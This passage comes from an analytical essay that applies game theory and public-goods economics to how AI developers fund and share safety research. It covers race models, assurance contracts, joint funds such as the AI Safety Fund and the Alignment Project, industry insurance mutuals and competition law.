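| Kept inside the company | Unreleased models and detailed records of how they behave | Little, unless the company runs the tests for them or grants access |

The automated research combined two of these, since its code is public but the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is not. Outsiders can therefore reuse the method but cannot repeat the result most relevant to a leading developer.

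Google DeepMind's publication of poor results is a purer case of sharing, because it can save rivals from spending a year on an approach that doesn't work and brings the company little direct benefit. But publishing can help a developer hire researchers and improve its standing with regulators, so it doesn't prove that the developer cares about its rivals' safety.

Anthropic says it can't pursue many of its listed research directions itself, so publishing the list makes sense if it expects to benefit from work that others fund. It prefers secure laboratories for weapons-related tests because the details could themselves be dangerous.

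A more general reason for caution is that a safety finding may also make models more capable, as training from human preferences did. Blomquist and colleagues describe a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with military or security uses. They add that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities, so a less advanced developer might be unable to use them even if it had the details.

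Added capability can raise ℓ and lower h in the formula for the funder's incentive. Suppose a rival's use of a method reduces the shared risk by an amount worth 2 to each developer, but also makes the rival's models more capable, which adds 3 to that risk. Everyone is then 1 worse off for each rival that gets the method, and the funder should keep it private even if it doesn't care about losing customers. If the extra capability added only 1, sharing would still be worthwhile.

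Outsiders will rarely know which of these is closer to the truth, and a developer protecting its profits can give the same explanation as one worried about danger. One way to tell them apart is to ask the developer to show the finding to an independent body that must keep it secret. Rivals would get nothing to copy, so a developer worried only about the spread of capabilities should have little reason to refuse.

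## How a race in capabilities changes the incentive to contribute

Safety research costs a developer money, and in a race it can also make the developer fall behind, because the researchers and chips it uses for safety can't make its next model more capable. Racing also leaves less time for anyone to do the research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would make it much harder for them to cooperate on essential safety research.

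Formal models of AI races mostly support this worry. Their results differ on whether more rivals and more information make a race more dangerous, and the models rarely include safety research that one developer pays for and others can use.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several developers competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each developer has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of precaution s from 0 to 1. The developer with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e measures the enmity between developers, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is large, who finishes first depends more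 on capability than on how much precaution each developer gives up.

Suppose no developer knows its own capability or anyone else's. If one of n developers reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, the chance of disaster is now ε higher.

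These balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, developers take full precautions. With more developers, each takes fewer precautions, because its own carelessness harms it only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more rivals. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each developer knows | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
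| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous because developers use it to decide when to take risks. A developer that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest developer always wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a close race is dangerous.

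Both results have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. When each developer knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding developers can also reduce the risk. With μ at 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two developers to 0.5% with five, because only weak developers take risks in this case and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

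Developers can sometimes do better as a group by skipping safety precautions. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. When the final prize is large and close, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if s(1 − p) is above 1. If s is 1.5, this means p must be below 0.33. At that same speed, when p is above 0.78, developers that copy whatever succeeds end up developing safely without regulation. Regulation helps only when p is between those two values.

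That range contains two of the games from earlier sections. Up to a p of about 0.67, a developer gains by cutting corners even if its rival is careful, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. From 0.67 to 0.78, it prefers to be careful if its rival is, but cutting corners is the less risky choice when it is unsure what the rival will do.

Neither model includes shared research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer chooses a level of precaution once, for its own project, and can't publish findings that help the others. Developers also can't watch a rival and respond, which matters a great deal.

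### Racing or pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can each change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. While that developer is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

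Until then, developer i earns profit at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability, A_j is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Development has no direct cost, so the developers slow down only to avoid disaster. "Pacing" means that they move along the threshold at speed g. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader waits for it when waiting pays.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, λ, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give a race from the threshold the same value as it has under the real pattern of risk. The example in the last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

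| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth that both developers get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, they both prefer to race. The upper cut-off is what a developer gives up by slowing down while its rival continues to race. It is higher because the developer loses the growth from its own capability, while its rival's progress harms it whether or not it slows down. If the hazard is above this cut-off, a developer would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

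Between the cut-offs, the developers are in an Assurance game, though Fudenberg and Koh don't use the name. In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.9 and one developer is at the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. They calculate its payoffs against a rival that always races, and the other two payoffs follow from the same formulas.

| | Rival will pace once it catches up | Rival will always race |
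|---|---|---|
| **Leader paces** | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| **Leader races** | 0.345 | 0.345 |

The leader does best if both developers slow down and worst if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the leader races, the rival never catches up, so the leader's outcome doesn't depend on what the rival does. Under the earlier formula for trust thresholds, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will too.

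That figure is encouraging, but it depends on the hazard being high. If the hazard were 0.6, the leader would get 0.385 by racing and still only 0.370 by letting a cooperative rival catch up, so it would rather keep its lead. Two evenly matched developers would prefer to pace together at that hazard.

Supporters of a race between countries usually see a different game, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent as a Prisoner's Dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every cognitive task.) A country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its opponent does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible and think a country's own choices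 affect whether its opponent races. If so, the countries' situation is much closer to the middle row of Fudenberg and Koh's results than to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What faster safety progress does to the race

Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs, because a developer gives up less speed by staying at the threshold. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cut-off from 1 to 0.8, which is below the hazard, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

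The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance. Faster safety progress then makes racing safer too, because racing developers pull away from the threshold more slowly. With a discount rate of 3, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.5 if the hazard grows by up to about 7.5 per unit of distance. This limit falls as safety research speeds up, but only to 4 as g approaches 1. If the hazard grows by 3 per unit, racing remains an equilibrium at any rate of safety progress below the maximum speed of development, so the developers would still need some reason to expect each other to pace.

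Hidden capabilities make that expectation harder to maintain. Suppose a developer's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. It can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't close, even by racing as soon as it finds out. Between the cut-offs, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard, the longest delay that permits pacing is about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. Above the upper cut-off, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the delay, but hidden progress makes racing together an equilibrium too.

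Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information about developers' progress increases the danger. The results differ mostly because of timing. If developers choose only once, learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. If they can respond to each other, a developer has less to gain by speeding up when it expects its rival to notice.

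Neither developer can contribute to safety research in this model, which is its main limitation for studying how that research is supplied. The threshold advances at speed g whatever the developers do, so the model can't show whether either of them would pay to make it advance faster.

Its formulas do show the value of faster progress. If two level developers are pacing, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases each one's value by about 4%. If they are racing and the hazard is a constant 0.9, the same improvement is worth nothing to them, because they are above the threshold either way and the danger there doesn't change. But if the hazard grows with distance at the rate that gives an effective hazard of 0.9, the improvement increases each racing developer's value by about 5%. A race therefore removes the reason to fund safety research when the hazard is constant and slightly strengthens it when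 the hazard grows with distance. In the two cases where the research has value, the rival gains as much as the developer that funds it, so each still has a reason to wait for the other.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that choose how much to spend on safety. Spending more on speed improves a developer's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making that AGI safe. In the model, dividing a fixed amount of industry resources among more developers shifts spending from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives.

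They also find a critical market size above which developers continue to race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer developers, each expects to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

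To see how this can happen, suppose (again with invented numbers) that the first developer to build AGI gains 10 if it goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 20. If two developers race, they are equally likely to finish first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −8 | −5, −5 |

Building AGI alone has an expected value of −2, so A holds back if it thinks B will. If B races, A loses 8 on average from the risk of disaster whatever it does, but racing gives it an even chance of the prize, so A races too. This is an Assurance game. If success were worth 20 instead of 10, building AGI alone would have an expected value of 4, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Developers may therefore find it easier to stop a race when none of them expects to gain by racing alone.

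When B races, A's expected loss from a disaster is the same whether or not A races, so it doesn't affect A's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same for the timing of deployment, and concludes that making the catastrophe bigger doesn't deter anyone from racing. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion because a leader in their model can reduce the danger by slowing down. Fear of disaster encourages restraint only when one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely.

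In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving developers more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical market size, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because a developer can put more into both speed and safety. Above that size, they increase the danger.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing can also reduce safety if the effort needed to make a system safe rises steeply enough with its performance. For example, if cheaper chips let a developer double a model's performance, but that quadruples the safety work it needs, then doubling the safety budget leaves the model less safe than before.

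The same paper finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can produce as much safety as desired. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it can win the race and still pay for safety. Such a subsidy creates the large developer from the earlier examples, which funds safety research because it can't count on anyone else to do so. Much then depends on choosing the right developer and on the others being unable to catch up.

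### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify a capabilities race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, so developers in this model don't choose how much to contribute either.

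A developer compares the danger it would avoid by taking one more month with what the month would cost it. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, a month's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. For N developers that choose separately, the requirement rises to

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term is Nr because each developer counts only its own part of the danger it adds. The second is there because a delay gives rivals a better chance of the prize.

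In Gan's figures, the requirement with three developers is 0.25% a month under a common rule and 8.3% in a race. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3%.

| Arrangement | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
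| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would use half their computing power for research. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The model shows what would have to be true for companies to race that fast.

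The importance of the prize also depends on the order in which Gan makes two changes. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

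One developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. When one of the three adopts the rule's research share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should slow down if one developer can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a developer is worth without it, where N is the number of developers. The threshold is 3 times with three developers and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up.

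Gan finds that if all capability findings were published immediately, developers would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move every developer closer to danger, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Complete spillovers would therefore be useful because they destroy the incentive to do capability research. This is more of a thought experiment than a policy, because real publication is delayed, covers only some of the research and also reaches foreign rivals.

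In this model, the only reason to slow down is to give safety research more time. Each extra month lets safety knowledge build up before the next level of capability, but it also adds a month of exposure to the current models. If safety research produced nothing, a delay would only add exposure, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. By funding safety research, a developer therefore also makes restraint more worthwhile, at least up to a point.

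### When better safety research speeds up the race

If safety research makes moving fast less dangerous, developers may respond by moving faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers didn't change their behaviour. But they raise the share of computing they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, developers' response cancels 26% to 34% of the gain in safety.

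Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, each spends the other 75% on capability research, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%.

Whether developers offset the safety gain by taking fewer precautions depends on what the research does. A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues produces two very different cases. If two developers don't know their own or each other's capability, and μ and e both equal 1, each chooses a precaution level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

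Suppose a published finding halves the speed that developers lose by taking precautions. The developer with the highest c − s/2 then wins, which is equivalent to doubling μ to 2. Both developers then take full precautions, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Suppose instead that the finding halves the danger of skipping precautions, so the chance of disaster becomes (1 − s)/2. If both developers kept their precautions at 0.5, the chance would fall to 25%. But skipping precautions now adds less risk, while it improves each developer's chance of winning as much as before. Both therefore reduce their precautions to zero, and the chance of disaster returns to 50%. The research ends up making neither developer safer or more likely to win.

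The results are this extreme because the model is so simple, and Gan's partial losses are probably more typical. Still, the results suggest that in a race, research that reduces the alignment tax is a better investment than research that makes carelessness less dangerous. A deception detector could do either. It would reduce the tax if it replaced months of slower testing. But if it gave developers the confidence to release models they would otherwise have held back, they would use some of its benefit to move faster.

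A developer that expects its rivals to use a safety finding to develop AI faster has less reason to fund the research or publish the result, much as if the finding had improved the rivals' products. A limit on how fast developers can develop AI removes this problem, so they might be more willing to share safety research after agreeing on one.

### Does alignment research need a fast frontier?

One argument for moving fast is that alignment research depends on the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons for this view. Findings about weaker models may not carry over to models with human-level or greater abilities, so researchers need powerful models to study. Powerful models can also do some of the research, as both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned. Slowing development achieves less than it seems to if it also slows alignment research.

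The earlier examples seem to differ in how much they depend on a capable model. Chen and colleagues' automated safety researchers might have achieved less with a weaker model than Claude Opus 4.8, but the J-lens works on much smaller models.

Racing can be unsafe even if progress in safety depends strongly on progress in capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose the safety threshold advances at a base rate of 0.2 plus 0.6 times the speed of the leading developer. At a full speed of 1, the threshold advances at 0.8, so capabilities pull ahead. At half speed, both advance at 0.5. During a pause, the threshold advances at only 0.2, so the dependence makes a complete pause less useful. Racing would be safe only if the base rate and the multiplier, which nobody has measured, added up to at least 1.

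Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing would make technical safety research less likely to be effective. One reason, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, is that a race takes time and resources away from alignment. As a possible example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention OpenAI's team for building an automated alignment researcher, which the company disbanded in 2024, reportedly after failing to give it the 20% of computing power it had promised.

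People who argue for speed also confuse access to powerful models with a rapid supply of new ones. Researchers can keep studying a model while its developer pauses work on a successor, and they may learn more from two years with one model than from six months with each of four. A pause would delay only research that needs abilities no existing model has.

If much alignment research needs frontier models, the leading developer may be the only one able to supply some findings. It then can't rely on another developer to produce them, which removes one of the problems in the game of Chicken. But it could lose its lead by moving researchers and chips to safety, and its rivals have little reason to help it stay ahead.

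## Funding and commitment arrangements matched to each game

A developer that moves staff from its next model to safety research may get no help from its rivals. The arrangement that would persuade them to help depends on the game. The table applies four arrangements to the three invented two-developer games from the first section. In the Chicken column, the developers split the cost of the research if both contribute.

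| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor pays 1.5 of each contributor's cost | Both contribute | Still Chicken | Chance needed falls from 0.60 to 0.45 |
| The developers name one supplier | It would lose 1, so it refuses | It supplies the result and gains 4 | It would lose 6, so it refuses |
| Contributors get a refund if the project falls short | Works if the organiser would really scrap a useful half | No effect, since one contributor is enough | Contributing can't lose |
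| A law obliges both to contribute | Each gains 4 | Each gains 7, or 4 if they run separate projects | Each gains 4 |

### Paying for research or requiring it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer pays 6 to produce half of the result, and that half is worth 5 to it. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 therefore makes contributing the better choice whatever the other developer does. In the Assurance game, a lone contributor with the same subsidy would still lose almost 5. To remove that risk with subsidies alone, a donor would have to cover both developers' full costs, 12 in total.

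The donor can also get more research for the same money by paying a share of the cost instead of a fixed sum. The five developers that each value research at 4 ln(1 + X) together fund 3 units without a donor. A fixed grant of 3.5 raises the total to only 3.5, because it crowds out the developers' own funding. If the donor instead pays half the cost of every unit, the developers continue until 4/(1 + X) = 0.5, which gives 7 units. The donor still spends 3.5 but gets twice as much research. To reach the best total of 19, it would have to pay 80% of the cost.

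Subsidizing safety research is difficult because somebody has to decide what counts as a unit of it. A developer could relabel product work as safety research to collect the subsidy, since the two overlap so much.

A legal obligation avoids the need for a donor, and a developer may want one even if it would bind the developer itself. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to a tree that needs a day to say hello. According to The Decoder, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such a request makes sense, because a developer that would lose by acting alone gains if everyone has to act. (A large developer might also like rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford.)

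Mengesha proposes a lighter version, in which developers file plans for particular emergencies and post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act. The same arrangement could support research. In the example, a bond of more than 1 would be enough if someone outside the companies could tell whether each had done its half.

### Deciding who supplies the result

In Chicken, developers need an agreement on who will supply the research more than they need money. In the Volunteer's Dilemma with five developers, a law requiring each to run its own project would leave them no better off on average than if each had to guess whether another would volunteer. Naming one developer as the supplier would more than double their total gain.

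Subsidies make the research more likely but don't guarantee it. If a donor pays half of every volunteer's cost, the chance that nobody volunteers falls from 53% to 22%. The donor spends 3.9 on average, some of it on duplicate projects.

The named developer will ask why it must pay, and one answer is for developers to take turns. Over five similar projects, each developer pays 6 once and receives 50 in total. A developer that skips its turn saves 6 if another steps in. But if the arrangement then collapses and everyone goes back to guessing who will pay, it gets an average of 4 from each later project instead of 10. This should persuade most developers to take their turns early in the cycle, though much less so if they expect no projects after the fifth.

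The developers can also share the cost afterwards. The supplier pays 6, the other four each repay 1.2, and everyone ends up with 8.8. But once the supplier has published the method, the others have no reason to pay, so they have to sign the agreement first. The developers could also promise 6 to whichever of them delivers a working method, but then several might start work to win the prize and duplicate each other's work again.

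### Refunds and bonuses

In the Assurance game, each developer fears paying 6 and getting nothing. A contract can deal with this by refunding the money unless both contribute.

| | B contributes | B doesn't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A doesn't contribute** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A can now gain 4 by contributing and can't lose anything. A used to need at least a 60% chance that B would contribute, but now any chance is enough. When five developers must all pay, a developer also no longer needs to be 88% confident that each of the others will pay.

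In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman modeled people who choose how much to give toward a good with a known cost and get their money back if the total falls short. They showed that this refund rule leads to an efficient outcome once one rules out equilibria that rest on implausible choices. Their result assumes that contributors know how much the good is worth to one another, which AI companies may not.

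It is still an equilibrium for neither developer to contribute, because if B stays out, A gets 0 whether or not it joins. Even small costs of joining therefore matter. If each developer must spend 0.2 on legal fees that it can't recover, joining is worthwhile for A only if there is at least a 5% chance that B will join. If joining means keeping a team idle at a cost of 1, that chance must be at least 25%.

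Money is also easier to refund than work, because a developer that has spent a year on its half cannot get that year back. A donor could instead promise to pay 6 to any developer whose partner drops out. Unlike a subsidy, this guarantee costs the donor nothing if both developers finish.

Alexander Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, from *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), removes the remaining bad equilibrium. The organiser promises contributors a refund and a bonus if the project falls short. With a bonus of 1, A gets 4 by contributing if B contributes and 1 if B doesn't, compared with 0 for staying out. Contributing is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both contribute and the organiser never pays the bonus. The organiser could also charge each developer a fee of 1 on success, leaving each with 3 and the organiser with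 2 for taking the risk.

The organiser has to judge correctly how much each developer values the result, though. If a developer values it at only 5, it would lose by paying 6, so it may refuse. The organiser then owes a bonus to everyone who signed.

Neither contract solves a game of Chicken. When any three of five developers can complete the project by paying 3 each, a refund protects those who contribute if too few others do, and a bonus gives the first two a reason to sign. But each developer would still rather be one of the two that pay nothing. If all five choose at random whether to contribute, each with the same probability, a refund raises the chance of success only from 78% to 83%.

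The developers could try to prevent free-riding by writing a contract that takes effect only if all five sign, with each paying 1.8. But if one developer refused, the other four could still complete the project for 2.25 each and gain 7.75 each, so the one that refused would expect them to go ahead without it. A rule that everyone must sign is believable only when the project needs everyone, or when the others can't easily make a new deal.

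### A pledge that binds only when everyone has signed

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) apply an assurance contract to the capabilities race. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. In this version, the promise takes effect only if all competitors sign, so no developer puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first.

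The model builds on that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which developers take fewer precautions when they care more about beating their rivals. If e is this enmity and τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, the clause reduces the enmity to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

where d measures how much the developers dislike giving the money away. At d = 0, the donation is as good to them as winning, and at d = 1, it is as bad as a disaster. If the winner gives away everything, enmity falls to zero and all the developers take full precautions. Each then gets 1 − d, because it no longer matters who wins.

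A developer should sign if 1 − d is at least what it expects from an ordinary race. With two developers, e = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, a race in which everyone's capability is public is worth about 0.58 to each, so they should sign if d is at most 0.42. With five developers, the race is more dangerous and worth about 0.33 to each, so they should sign if d is at most 0.67. Bova and colleagues conclude that developers have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous.

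A developer might want to back out of a clause after learning that it is winning, even though the clause can still leave it better off. Suppose the leader would take precautions of 0.5 without a clause, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If d is 0.4, a clause that gives away 62.5% of the prize is just enough to make full precautions worthwhile, and it raises the leader's expected payoff to 0.75. The leader would still prefer to give away less than everything. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause gains nothing from signing one.

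That exception is serious, because requiring everyone to sign gives every developer a veto. As with a plain refund, it is also still an equilibrium for nobody to sign. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that wins such a prize may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. The clause would also do little to pay for safety research directly, since the money would arrive only after somebody had built the AI that the research was meant to make safe.

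### Helping the least careful developer

With a weakest-link good, funding has to reach whichever developer is keeping the minimum low. In the earlier example, one developer's higher costs held all five to 1 unit of care, so subsidising the other four would achieve nothing. If a donor paid half of that developer's costs, all five would be willing to take 3 units, and a subsidy of 3 would leave them about 4.9 better off in total.

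The other four might provide this subsidy themselves, for example by lending engineers. The alternative is a mandate, which helps only if it covers the least careful developer. If that developer is in another country, a national law could raise costs for the more careful developers without raising the minimum level of care.

### Two joint funds

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *AI Safety Fund* page, these four companies and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. The fund supports independent research and outside testing of advanced models.

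The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second round's 11 projects, which were chosen from over 100 proposals and share more than $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that look for scheming by AI agents. The forum asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the grants in December 2025. In between, the organisation that ran the fund closed and the forum took over. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which an earlier grant helped to produce. The test checks whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses.

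A shared test like this is a sensible use of joint money, since every developer can run it. But the fund is tiny, given that four of the world's richest technology companies financed it with philanthropists. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, $10 million would pay for about 33 researchers for one year.

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the government invited other funders to join. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

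OpenAI joined after others had already paid. In a simple model of free-riding, that is a reason to give less, so OpenAI probably had other motives. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said that no organisation working in isolation would solve the hardest problems, and that the project complemented the company's internal work. Reputation could easily have mattered too.

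The UK AI Security Institute's page for *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the funders, but not Google, Meta or xAI. All seven companies can use whatever the 60 funded projects publish. The three that aren't listed look like free-riders, though Google pays into the AI Safety Fund and publishes a lot of its own safety research.

The choice of projects reduces the risk of crowding out, because developers are unlikely to have paid for much of this work themselves. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit developing a safe-by-design system called Scientist AI, and others went to economists and mathematicians. The weakness is that the fund may not return, so research groups can't plan several years of work around it. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer, but the project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely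 in 2026. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### What happened to members' budgets at SEMATECH

Joint research can also lead companies to spend less. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, and the federal government contributed about $100 million a year. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tested two theories about it in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996). Members' research spending should have risen if the consortium committed them to work that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fallen if it mostly stopped them from duplicating one another's work.

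Irwin and Klenow estimated that members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as support for the second theory. Under that theory, the government has less reason to contribute because the members would benefit from sharing even without a subsidy.

In a game of Chicken, a fall in research spending after developers formed a consortium would be a success, since they would get the same result for less money. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where developers do too little research, it could be a bad sign. A consortium for AI safety would therefore need a rule about what members spend outside it. Otherwise, a developer could pay its dues and cut its own safety team's budget by the same amount.

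### Insurers as funders

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require each leading developer to carry insurance against catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it owns alone, but developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its policyholders. A mutual would have a reason to pay for research that reduces everyone's losses.

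Competing insurers have their own free-rider problem. If one pays for research that makes a developer safer, another that paid nothing can offer that developer a lower premium. A single mutual insurer for the whole industry would keep the benefit of the research it funded. Because membership would be the easiest way to satisfy the law, developers would in effect have to take part in a joint research venture.

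American nuclear power is the model for this arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up an institute to inspect plants, do research and share good practice. They also set up a mutual insurer that covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. An ordinary insurer already covered plants before the accident, which suggests that insurance alone isn't enough. The threat of government regulation also helps keep the arrangement working.

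Insurance could raise a lot of money. Insurers told the paper's author that they might charge 6 to 10% of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at 6%, they would pay $600 million a year in total. A tenth of that would employ 200 researchers. This only indicates the scale, because the author expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million, and a mutual would set its own prices.

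Insurers would probably fund only some kinds of research. The paper says they can't be expected to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their policyholders' existing products. If courts judge developers by industry practice, a monopoly insurer might even avoid research that raises the standard, because all its policyholders would then have to meet it. An insurer is therefore better suited to the weakest-link problem of getting every developer to adopt known methods than to the search for new ones. The paper argues that strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm however careful they were, would weaken a monopoly insurer's reason to avoid research that raises the standard.

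### Where competition law gets in the way

American law forbids competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. It is more lenient towards joint research, where courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Since 1984, companies that notify the authorities of a joint research venture have generally had to pay only actual damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose a private lawsuit. The distinction fits d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which customers can be better off when firms cooperate on research but not on output.

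Funding outside researchers through an independent body is fairly safe under competition law. Naming one developer to build a deception detector is probably safe too, as long as the others remain free to build their own. An agreement to delay models until every developer has adopted a safety method is riskier because it could look like an agreement to limit output, though a weakest-link good may require it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists competition law among the obstacles to cooperation and suggests that a government-approved insurance mandate could protect joint work on safety practices.

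Developers should find it easier to cooperate on some topics. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing research even with competitors, such as ways to evaluate risks and thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high. It compares these with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, which gives neither manufacturer much of an advantage over the other.

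### The pledges of September 2026

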